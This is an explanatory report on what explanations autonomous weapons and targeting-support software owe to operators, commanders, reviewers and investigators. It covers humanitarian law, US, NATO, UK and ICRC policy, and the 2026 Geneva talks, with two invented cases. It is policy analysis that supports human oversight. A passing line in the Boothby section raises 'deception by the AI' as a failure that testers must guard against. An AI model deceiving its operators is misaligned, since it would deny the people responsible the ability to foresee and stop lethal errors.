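# Explanation requirements for autonomous weapons under different battlefield information conditions

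## Weapons, operators and the meaning of an explanation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Armed forces use both. The operator is the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon, or who acts on the software's recommendation. Operators answer for results that a machine helped to produce, so many lawyers, engineers and officials want them to have explanations. An explanation is information that tells a person why a system produced an output, or what it would do in other circumstances.

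Wood notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that both the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the US Department of Defense name explainability as a factor in the responsible use of autonomous weapons. It is much less clear what an explanation should contain, and whether one kind can serve both someone who has eight seconds to use it and someone who has two days.

### Which systems count

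The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is close to one that the ICRC and the Pentagon share, and Wood describes it as increasingly accepted. Diplomats negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have had more trouble agreeing on the wording. In September 2025 they argued over whether "identify" should appear alongside "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December, the draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, CCW GGE (2025), included the word. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening, even if a person sets the target parameters beforehand.

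In September 2026 the group's chair put two further understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first is that a system's capabilities matter, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. The second is that a weapon remains an autonomous weapon if the system determines what to hit within a class of targets, which is different from attacking a particular enemy formation that the attackers have picked out themselves. The treaty's 128 member states then agreed the non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

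The definition that the ICRC and the Pentagon share does not require artificial intelligence, and many weapons that fit it contain little or none. Wood's examples include anti-radiation missiles, which find and attack objects that emit the radio signature of a radar station or jammer; close-in weapon systems, which defend against missiles at short range and work mainly from the speed and heading of whatever is approaching; and some anti-tank munitions, which track heavy vehicles by sound, ground vibration or radar. Militaries have had weapons like these for decades. For most of them, the written rule is the explanation. For example, a gun fired because the object came in above a set speed on a heading towards the ship. Wood goes further and argues that operators need to predict such weapons, not explain them. Remotely piloted drones may leave every targeting decision to a human, as Anews'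 *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes. Those drones are not autonomous weapons, though they are often mistaken for them.

Lavender and The Gospel are two reported examples of decision support. The Israeli army has used them to identify alleged targets in Gaza, and journalists have reported that such tools generated lists of people and selected objectives. The Romanian news article *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (Prompt Media, 2026) classes them as algorithmic support for target identification and warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) makes the same distinction, describing software that detects a target and presents it to an operator, who decides whether to engage, as "not autonomous per se".

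*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a ten-step scale of automation on which two neighbouring steps differ only in what happens if the human does nothing. At one step the system acts only if the human approves, while at the next it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a fixed time. Military writers say that the human is "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second; "off the loop" means that nobody oversees the weapon while it operates. In 2003 a US Army Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Puscas recounts that the operators had ten seconds to veto, too little training, and displays that were confusing and at times wrong. They formally had control, but it is hard to see how they could have used it.

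### Two invented cases

An air-defence crew guards an airfield with an autonomous gun, in airspace that friendly helicopters also use. Once the crew switches it on, the system tracks incoming objects, sorts them into missiles, drones and aircraft using a model trained on examples, and fires at those it classifies as hostile. The crew has about eight seconds between the alert and the first shot to press a stop button.

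A planning cell consists of an intelligence analyst, a legal adviser and the commander who approves strikes. Overnight, software nominated twelve buildings as targets based on drone video, intercepted signals and older reports. The commander must decide by the following evening. Until then, the cell can ask where a nomination came from, reject it, or send a drone for another look.

The crew's decision is time-critical because events force it within seconds or a few minutes, while the cell's is deliberative because people have hours or days to question the evidence and seek more.

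### Why learned models are opaque

A programmer who writes the rule for a close-in gun can point to the line that contains the speed threshold. Engineers build the crew's classifier without writing such a line. They supply many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal values until its outputs match the labels. The distinction between a drone and a helicopter is then spread across all those values, and usually no single value represents "rotor" or "wing". Engineers call such a model a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them.

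Wood distinguishes two reasons for this. Some programs have too many interconnected parts for a person to work through in practice, although in principle someone could. With machine learning, this may be impossible even in principle, because even the designer cannot fully trace what the system has learned or how it gets from its training data to a particular output. There are simpler models, such as linear models, which multiply each input by a visible weight and add up the results, so anyone can check the sum. But Puscas considers such models far less powerful than black-box ones, and in 2022 she thought this trade-off between transparency and power still defined the field.

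Training sets also never include every object from every angle in every kind of weather, so the classifier will sometimes have to process a combination that its developers never tested. Because the classifier is opaque, it is hard to predict which combinations it will get wrong.

Some opaque systems may still be acceptable. Wood's counterexample is the AI pilots that outperformed humans in several respects in a dogfighting competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their choices are almost certainly opaque, but he thinks mistakes about targets are much less likely in combat between fighter jets. That seems right when two hostile jets are alone in the sky, but it would not apply at the airfield, where helicopters from the crew's own side fly through the gun's field of fire.

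### Transparency, explainability, interpretability, predictability

Authors use these four words for neighbouring things, and they do not agree on the borders.

Puscas separates transparency from explainability by time. Transparency lets the operator understand the system's actions as they happen, while explainability looks back at what the machine did. Wright and colleagues observe that some researchers use "transparency" for something the machine provides and others for the understanding the operator gains. The 2014 definition they build on treats transparency as a quality of the interface and covers the system's reasoning, intent, performance and future plans. Under that definition, a line on the crew's screen giving the reason for a hostile rating is transparency, but it is also clearly an explanation, even though it isn't retrospective.

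The simplest solution is to let transparency and explanation overlap. Transparency is information shown during operation about what the system is doing, why, and what outcomes it predicts. The "why" is an explanation given live. An explanation given afterwards can be longer, and its reader already knows the outcome.

Puscas defines interpretability as the ability to present outputs in terms a human can understand, with enough data for the human to predict an outcome. She uses explainability for the internal logic, though she notes that people often use the two words interchangeably. Her "interpretability" also comes close to predictability, which is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, whether or not they know why. Wood shows why the conditions matter with the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Nobody can foresee exactly what the drone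 will do, because nobody knows what is down there, but the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. Wood thinks the useful question is whether people can foresee what the drone will do given what it meets.

Treaty drafters also treated some of these as separate properties. The draft that states considered in August 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as set out in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The final version omitted all four, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

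A requirement for "transparency" is risky because a supplier could meet it with a live display, a log for investigators or a better manual, each of which fits someone's definition of the term. It is safer to specify which information must reach which person, and when.

### What an operator has to grasp

Situation awareness is the standard account of what an operator needs to have in mind. Mica Endsley, who developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, described three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Puscas illustrates them with a tactical commander. At level 1, the commander knows the location, type and capabilities of the forces in the area. At level 2, he or she understands how the arrival of some enemy aircraft affects the mission. At level 3, the commander can project where and how those aircraft will attack, and can choose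 a response. Each level depends on the one before it. Wright and colleagues stress that awareness also takes time to build, which is a problem for a crew that may have seen little activity on screen before an alert.

In 2014 Jessie Chen and other researchers used this account to build the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which describes what a system should display. An "agent" here is software that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Each level of display supports one level of awareness. The messages below are invented examples for the crew's gun.

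| Level | What the operator grasps | What the system shows | Example message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is present | What the system is trying to do | "Tracking object 14. Preparing to fire." |
| 2 | What it means | Why | "Rated hostile: size and flight path match an attack drone. No friendly identification signal." |
| 3 | What will happen next | What should happen, and how uncertain that is | "Firing in 6 seconds. Hit expected 1 km short of runway. 15% chance that object is a friendly helicopter." |

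The level 2 message is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. If the classifier reacted to glare on the camera, an explanation about flight paths is worse than none. The 15% in the level 3 message comes from a confidence score, the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. This score needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is actually right. Of a hundred objects with this score, about fifteen should turn out to be helicopters.

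A fuller display is not necessarily better. Before running their experiments, Wright and colleagues expected that some access to the software's reasoning would help people but that more would overload them.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

The experiments by Wright and colleagues also make it easy to see how to count good decisions. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent named RoboLeader suggested changes of route. Its suggestions were right 66% of the time. For each one the participant could accept or reject, which gives four possible results:

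- correct acceptance: the advice was right and the person took it
- incorrect acceptance: the advice was wrong and the person took it anyway
- correct rejection: the advice was wrong and the person turned it down
- incorrect rejection: the advice was right and the person turned it down

A participant who accepted every suggestion without reading anything would score 66% overall but catch none of the bad suggestions. A single accuracy figure hides this, so correct acceptance and correct rejection need to be reported separately.

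The split matters for explanations because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An explanation that only makes the advice sound convincing will increase both correct and incorrect acceptances. The planning cell has to act to accept a target, whereas the air-defence crew accepts by doing nothing. For the air-defence crew, an incorrect acceptance may kill a helicopter crew, while an incorrect rejection lets a drone through to the airfield.

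### Time, quality and amount

The crew and the cell differ most obviously in how much time they have. The quality and amount of information also affect what an explanation can do. Each of these three factors can vary independently, so a problem attributed to lack of time may have another cause.

The type of system does not determine how much time the operator has. Decision-support software may nominate a moving vehicle that will be out of sight in ninety seconds, which puts the analyst in much the same position as the crew.

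Quality covers whether information is current, accurate and consistent, and whether an enemy has tampered with it. The crew has eight seconds either way, but its information is good on a clear day with a working radar and bad under jamming. The cell may have two days and a six-week-old photograph, and the extra time helps little unless somebody uses it to get a new one. In one version of the convoy task, RoboLeader's messages included the time at which the underlying intelligence had arrived. This added no detail about the road, but it let participants judge how stale the intelligence was.

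Information quality can also drop between the sensor and the operator. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Puscas attributes the misidentification to a poorly designed display, which made the controllers think the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was moving away.

Amount is how much of the relevant information the operator has. Wright and colleagues varied it between their two experiments. The map marked possible hazards only on the convoy's current route in the low-information experiment, but also on the proposed alternative in the high-information one. The task was the same and RoboLeader was wrong equally often, but only participants in the high-information experiment could compare the two routes themselves. A large amount of information can still be poor. If the planning cell has forty reports on a building and all of them trace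 back to one informant, it has only a single unconfirmed claim.

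## Finding out what law and military policy require

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for the conduct of war, contains no duty to explain a machine's output. But Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains most of the rules on attacks, requires commanders to find out or judge certain things. Someone setting an explanation requirement can use those duties to work out what the machine has to show.

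At the September 2026 talks in Geneva, Utrecht University's delegation called predictability "an implicit operational necessity", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegation reasoned that nobody can take precautions or weigh civilian harm without foreseeing what an attack will do. Lawyers have not settled how much human involvement the rules require. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, stated that its study of that question maps the issues and possible gaps and is not legal advice.

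### What each duty asks a commander to know

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, so it doesn't cover the crew's fear of hitting a friendly military helicopter, however serious. If an air ambulance also uses the airfield, the commander has to know how often the classifier mistakes air ambulances for drones in the weather and traffic expected that night. Tests can measure this without anyone understanding how the classifier works.

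Explanations help show how far a weapon's hit rate can be trusted. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concedes that they would not improve a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants. But they would show the limits of that ability, because operators running the weapon in a simulator could see which cues it detected and how it responded to unfamiliar ones. She cites loitering munitions, which search an area for targets. Some can detect a radar but not the civilians next to it, and a high hit rate against radars would not reveal this problem.

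An average accuracy rate is less useful to the planning cell. If the software is right about 90% of the buildings it nominates, a commander who approves all twelve should expect roughly one mistake but won't know which building it is. The rule of distinction applies to each building separately, so the cell needs to see the basis for each nomination.

When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The commander therefore has to know that the doubt exists. A calibrated confidence score can show the doubt, but a display that replaces a score of 60% with the word "military" hides it. The protocol sets no percentage at which doubt begins, so somebody has to decide what score should stop an attack. The cell also needs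 an explanation of where the doubt comes from. A score of 60% might reflect a blurred photograph, which another drone flight could fix, or two informants who contradict each other, which another flight might not resolve.

The rule of proportionality probably provides the strongest legal case for requiring an explanation. Under this rule, commanders may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They can learn a good deal about the harm from tests of the weapon's accuracy and blast radius, but these tests don't measure the military advantage of an attack. If the software labels a building "military objective, 87%," a commander can't judge the advantage of attacking it without knowing whether the software identified it as a headquarters or a store full of blankets.

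The gun's crew cannot do any weighing in eight seconds, so someone has to do it before the crew switches the gun on, for example by deciding where wreckage may fall and along which approaches the gun may fire. Salmanowitz describes a similar proposal, in which operators set thresholds of acceptable harm for particular objectives in advance. She also suggests programming a weapon to fire only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. That could work, but only if the explanation is faithful, because a classifier that reacts to glare but reports a flight path would still pass the check.

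Planners must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and take all feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm. Many states read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so the obligation depends partly on how much time is available. The planning cell has a day, so it can reasonably be expected to check. An explanation helps the analyst see what to check. If a nomination depends on one intercepted phone call, for example, the analyst can ask who was holding the phone. Without that information, the analyst can do little more than look at the same picture the software used and accept its nomination. For the crew, nearly all feasible precautions come before activation, in the choice of sector, hours and types of target, which depends on tested reliability.

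The duty to cancel applies once an attack is under way. Those responsible must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Past test results cannot satisfy this duty, because it concerns a particular attack at a particular moment. The crew needs to see what the gun is about to hit, any sign that contradicts the classification, and how much time is left to stop the attack. It does not need a full account of the classifier's reasoning, which it could not read in time. The words "becomes apparent" leave a gap, because a contradiction that the system does not display may never become apparent to anyone. A requirement can close that gap by specifying which contradictions the system must display.

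Before a new weapon is used, Article 36 of the protocol requires the state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer needs evidence, mainly from tests, of how the weapon behaves in the circumstances where it is meant to be used. Because the reviewer has months and can consult engineers, long technical explanations that would be useless in a control room can also help them judge whether good test results will hold in other circumstances.

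States apply Article 36 unevenly. In the September talks recorded by the United Nations, Ukraine's delegation pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some states party to it have none. Ukraine also wanted to keep a separate clause on modified weapons. That clause matters for learned models because retraining can change how a model behaves without visibly changing the weapon.

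### Whether opacity is itself a legal problem

None of these duties bans black-box systems. Salmanowitz reports that many experts, including some at the US Department of Defense, consider autonomous weapons lawful in principle as long as some uses of them could comply with the law. The legal argument against opacity is therefore indirect. Opacity can prevent a commander from foreseeing what a weapon will do, and a commander who cannot foresee this cannot take proper precautions or weigh the harm the weapon may cause.

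The reply is that a weapon that makes fewer mistakes protects civilians better than one whose mistakes people can understand. Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers examine this trade-off in work summarized by the Asser Institute (2024). Simpler, readable models predict less accurately, which makes a weapon less reliable. Kwik and van Engers look for a balance in existing rules, including the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimize the risk to civilians.

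Suppose that an opaque classifier mistakes 2 in 1,000 civilian aircraft for drones, and a simpler, readable one mistakes 10. Choosing the readable one for its explanations would endanger eight more aircraft per 1,000, which looks hard to justify under a duty to minimise risk. But suppose both figures come from summer trials and the army is moving the gun somewhere with snow. Engineers can inspect the readable model for rules that depend on a dark background. With the opaque one, they may have to run new trials or guess. So the reply is strong when testers have covered the conditions of use, and much weaker otherwise.

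Kwik and van Engers also raise the matter of blame. It is hard to hold people responsible for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen, and a court might consider an unexplainable model's error unforeseeable. This is a real problem if nobody measured the model's error rate. It seems less serious if testers measured the rate and gave it to the commander, who could then foresee that some errors would occur, though not which ones.

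William Boothby, a retired deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, raises ten questions on this subject in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (June 2026). He asks whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He also asks whether good test results can replace an explanation, since a system may have reached the right answers in its tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic might later lead to a disastrous output. He leaves the second question open, although it is the one a weapons reviewer most needs answered.

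Boothby also wonders whether anyone can explain the combined output of several AI systems that feed one another, even if each part makes sense alone. The planning cell could easily face this problem if one program transcribes the intercepts, another labels the video and a third ranks the buildings. He considers the objection that humans make mistakes too, probably more of them as war speeds up. He answers that investigators can identify and understand a person's error, and others can learn from it, whereas with AI this may take too long or be impossible. But people's accounts of their own split-second decisions are not always reliable, so the difference may be smaller than he suggests.

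Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. Governments would set a threshold for each class of system based on its function and the damage a failure could do, and weapons reviewers would apply it. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require absolute confidence. In effect, he doubts that countries fighting for survival will give up a large advantage because the law, on one reading, requires explainable processes.

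According to the Lieber Institute account, once a system has passed that review, a commander may assume that the state has issued lawful equipment and may use it within the limits set by the review, whether it is an autonomous weapon or a decision-support tool. This assumption is reasonable for the equipment, but it does not cover the decision about a particular building. No reviewer can establish months ahead that a given house will be a military objective on a given evening, so the cell still needs its explanation even if the software has passed every test.

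The arrangement also demands a lot of the testers. Boothby wants their trials to replicate the tasks the system will perform and the nature, sources and quantity of the data it will process in use. He also wants them to check that the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed, whatever the cause, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI. A crew with eight seconds may find such a warning more useful than any explanation of how the classifier reached its result.

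### The wording in American, NATO, British and Red Cross texts

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires in its January 2023 edition that designs allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". In 2018, Salmanowitz quoted nearly the same phrase from the earlier edition and observed that it was unclear how much human influence is "appropriate" in a given situation. The directive is more concrete about interfaces, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

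The 2023 edition also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". If the technology must be explainable *by* relevant personnel, a supplier could comply by training an engineer to explain it, without changing the crew's screen. Weapons must also work as expected in realistic environments against enemies who adapt, and must complete engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. The time limit restricts how long the weapon may operate but does not guarantee anyone time to think.

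NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. Under the principle headed "Explainability and Traceability", "AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through verification and validation by NATO or its members. Although the heading refers to explainability, a well-documented review that no operator ever sees could satisfy this wording.

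In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence set out a principle under the heading "understanding": "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Designers must build in the means of achieving this from the start. The principle is more demanding than NATO's version because it includes outputs, and the planning cell can know how a system works in general without knowing why it picked a particular house. The ministry also accepts that people in different roles need different levels of understanding, and it considers full transparency about each system's workings neither desirable nor practicable.

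In 2021, the ICRC proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This proposal concerns explaining a weapon's effects, which is closer to predicting them than to explaining why a classifier produced its output. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC treated a draft clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, not as an extra burden.

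Two other limits that the ICRC wanted would make explanations easier to give. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. An explanation of why a tank counted as a target is much less likely to go out of date within hours than one for a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning but be in civilian use again by the time a weapon strikes it.

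Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that only nominates buildings falls outside it. The NATO and British principles cover military AI generally, so they would apply to the cell's software. Anyone who copies wording from these documents into a contract should first check for a newer edition, because the issuing bodies can revise them at any time.

### The text agreed in Geneva

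The UN talks produced several versions, which are easy to confuse. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not mention explainability. It would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use. States were also to use testing and training to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". The recommended measures included "understandable human-machine interfaces" and weapons that people could deactivate "in a timely manner".

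According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained in January 2026 that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The July 2026 draft included those terms and added explainability. States argued over the clause during the first week of September.

States that supported explainability in the debate recorded by the United Nations wanted different things. Spain called predictable, explainable and traceable systems cornerstones of compliance with the law, and Mexico linked the terms to human control and accountability. Peru asked for explainability of the systems' *effects*. Britain wanted the systems' performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who decide on their development and use. A good forecast of what the weapon will do could satisfy Peru's version but not Britain's, which requires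 someone to account for what the weapon did.

Britain added that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It took "traceable" to mean being able to reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, and thought this close enough to "explainable" that one word could cover both. Australia, too, worried about terms with separate technical meanings, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier. A qualifier is sensible because no system is perfectly predictable, but it leaves open who decides what is adequate.

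Utrecht University proposed dropping the labels and working their content into the rest of the text. It argued that a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covers predictability, and that a duty to ensure understanding already covers much of explainability. Because traceability was the least developed, the university suggested adding a sentence that requires states to keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned. This suggestion is the most useful contribution to the debate for someone writing a requirement, because an inspector can check whether a log exists.

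The four words were deleted from the text. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not attribute this deletion to either. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria later complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes. In the same session, the chair of the expert group said that the remaining text bases its measures for reducing risk on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

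The passage on control also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", according to a Korean report, OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. The United States led support for the new order, joined by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland and Norway, which had preferred the old order along with Pakistan, Brazil and China, secured an additional sentence: however a state exercises control, "human beings need to exercise judgement" to determine the measures that compliance requires, and must carry them out in practice. This would be difficult without understanding the weapon, so the sentence may restore some of what the deletion removed.

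States disagree about how much any of this binds them. On the closing day, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not call for constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript of the later meeting. In March, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* in The Straits Times had already reported that the United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient.

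Anyone citing the September text should use the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, because the UN's disarmament office lists two drafts of the report and two rolling texts alongside it (UNODA, 2026).

The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The ICRC regretted the result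 and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

Until at least late 2028, a requirement for explanations will probably have to come from national policy or the contract. The Geneva texts are about autonomous weapons, so they would not cover the planning cell's software in any case. The table compares the passages discussed above. None of them sets a minimum time for a person to read an explanation or describes how an explanation should change when a sensor fails.

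| Text | Demands an explanation? | Demands understanding? | Time or information conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | No | Only by implication, from the duties to verify, weigh and cancel | What is "feasible" depends on circumstances; doubt favours civilian status |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | Yes, relevant personnel must be able to explain technologies and data sources | Yes, trained operators must readily understand the interface | Limits on the period and area of engagements; realistic conditions and adaptive enemies |
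| NATO principle (2021, kept in 2024) | In the heading only | Yes, "appropriately" | None |
| UK principle (2022) | No | Yes, of systems and their outputs | None, though the level varies with the role |
| ICRC proposal (2021) | Yes, of effects | Yes, of effects | None |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | No | Yes, of capabilities, limitations and effects; also interfaces | "Timely" deactivation; effects in different circumstances |
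| Geneva draft, July 2026 | Yes, of operation and functioning | Yes, of use and effects | Testing in realistic and variable environments |
| Geneva final report, September 2026 | No | Yes, of use and anticipated effects | Effects in different circumstances |

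## Deciding who needs which explanation

A clause that reads only "the system shall be explainable" doesn't specify who wants the explanation, what it should cover or when it must be given. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines four existing definitions of an explanation into one that works well as a template. It defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand some matter, in a given context and with a given goal.

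For the air-defence crew, the target group might be trained gunners near the end of a night shift. The matter to be explained is why the gun rated object 14 hostile, the context is an alert with eight seconds left, and the goal is to decide whether to press the stop button. The same wording would rarely suit an accident investigator, whose context is an office three weeks later and whose goal is to find out whether the radar, the classifier or the crew went wrong.

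If a contract uses the word "representative," the explanation has to suit someone with the knowledge typical of the group, so a supplier cannot pass by showing that its own demonstrator understood the screen. The explanation can also come from a different system than the one that acted. Leue and colleagues describe a coffee machine that ignores an order and a phone app that then tells the owner the machine was cleaning itself. A separate program could likewise explain the gun's behavior to an investigator, using the gun's logs.

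### The people and their decisions

| Person | Decision | Question | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | What to change in the model or its training data | Which parts of the input led to this output, and should they have? | During development and after each failure |
| Tester | Which conditions to try next, and whether the results will hold in use | Where does the system fail, and what do the failures have in common? | Before approval and after each retraining |
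| Legal reviewer | Whether to approve the system, and within what limits | Can people foresee and limit its effects in the intended circumstances? | Months before first use |
| Commander who authorises | Whether to activate the weapon, or approve the strike | What will it do in today's conditions, or why this target? | Minutes to days before the attack |
| Operator who supervises | Whether to stop the weapon, or reject the recommendation | What is about to happen, and is anything wrong? | Before the shot, or before the recommendation expires |
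| Investigator | What went wrong and who has to act on it | What did the system detect and display, and what did people do? | Days to months afterwards |

One person can hold two of these roles. The planning cell's commander authorises strikes but is also an operator, because he or she acts on the software's recommendations. The cell's legal adviser judges particular buildings and is a different person from the legal reviewer, who judged the software months earlier.

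An explanation made for a designer rarely suits anyone else. Puscas reports that most methods for explaining how a learned model works are still so complex that mainly machine-learning experts can follow them. One expert she interviewed said that engineers tend to show where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Testers therefore need the freedom to look for failures themselves.

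The reviewer's conclusions have to reach the commander in a form the commander can use. The Lieber Institute article on opaque systems raises the question of what happens legally to a commander who authorises a mission with a system that a reviewer judged less than fully trustworthy. Whatever the answer, commanders can only respect limits they have been told about. A commander can apply an instruction like "Do not use over snow", but probably not a warning that "performance may degrade under distribution shift".

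The investigator comes last, but the investigator's needs have to be specified in advance, because nobody can reconstruct what the system failed to record. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the British campaign group Article 36, argues that a legal duty of explicability would help both those who review a weapon and those who later judge how people used it. It points out that civilian rules also treat explanation as part of the response to people harmed by automated processing. The table has no row for the relatives of a helicopter crew, though the investigator's findings may be the only explanation they ever get.

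### What to put in front of the operator

According to Puscas, people can control an autonomous system only if they can observe its status, understand how it behaves and influence what it does. Six kinds of content can serve those needs, and each lets the operator do something different.

The operator can tell from the system's status and mode who has to act. Puscas cites research on partly automated cars that found crashes when drivers thought the car was more automated than it was at that moment. The gun's crew could make the opposite mistake and believe the gun will wait for approval when it is set to fire unless somebody objects. They would then spend the eight seconds waiting for a prompt. Status also includes faults, such as a dead radar that leaves only the camera. For the cell, status means which sources feed the software and when the software last received anything from them.

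Showing the operator clearly what the system has detected lets them check the object against information the system lacks. A gunner who has just heard a pilot report his position on the radio needs only the object's place on the map to recognise the pilot, without an account of the gun's reasoning. The cell needs the outline of the nominated building, because a coordinate alone could fall on the house next door.

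Evidence for the classification lets the operator challenge it. It is the only one of the six items that mainly explains why the system classified the target as it did. For the crew, it should be one or two facts that they can check at once. For example, "no friendly identification signal" means little to a gunner who knows that one helicopter's transmitter broke that morning. For the cell, it should be a dated list of sources that the analyst can follow up.

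A percentage on its own isn't evidence. An operator who sees an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target has to decide whether that is high enough. As Puscas points out, the operator also doesn't know what the other 13% consists of, and might react differently if shown "13% uncertainty" instead. Matthew Johnson, one of the experts she interviewed, described such a system as AI that "mimics a relationship with the human via numbers".

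Operators need to know what the system will do next, and when, so they can decide whether to intervene and know how long they have to think. The crew needs a countdown. The analyst in the cell needs to know what happens to a target nomination if nobody answers, because one that lapses at midnight is much less dangerous than one that passes automatically to another unit.

An operator who knows the system's limits of valid use can tell when to distrust it. Some limits are easy to monitor, such as wind speed or sensor range, and the display can warn when conditions exceed them. Others are harder to monitor, because a classifier that was not trained on a certain type of helicopter may not flag it as unfamiliar. Mennatallah El-Assady, another of the experts in Puscas, wants systems that can report "I do not know" to the operator. That would be valuable only if the system can detect when it lacks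 a sound basis for an answer.

Finally, the operator has to know how to stop the system and what stopping it does. A button might halt only the next shot or shut down tracking altogether. The operator also has to know what will defend the airfield afterwards. If nothing will, the crew will hesitate to stop the system, so the requirement should cover the handover to manual control as well as the button. Staff in the cell likewise need to know whether a rejected building stays rejected or reappears the next night under a new number.

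### Wood's case for predictability

Most of that list concerns what the system is doing rather than why. The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks this balance is about right, and that enthusiasm for explainable AI has obscured it.

His argument starts from the many autonomous weapons that contain no opaque AI, such as anti-radiation missiles. Soldiers only have to predict how these weapons will behave, and training already teaches them to do that. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) supports the distinction, though for a different purpose. It calls for separate treatment of AI-powered weapons and criticizes existing treaties and norms for grouping them with conventional ones. But the crew's gun has a learned classifier, so this part of the argument does not settle their case.

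For opaque systems, Wood considers whether anyone supervises the weapon while it operates. If nobody does, nobody would be there to read an explanation given during operation. Reading explanations beforehand would not help much either. The weapon's behavior may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature and the light, so a full list of relevant factors would be too long to use, while a short one might omit a factor that turns out to matter.

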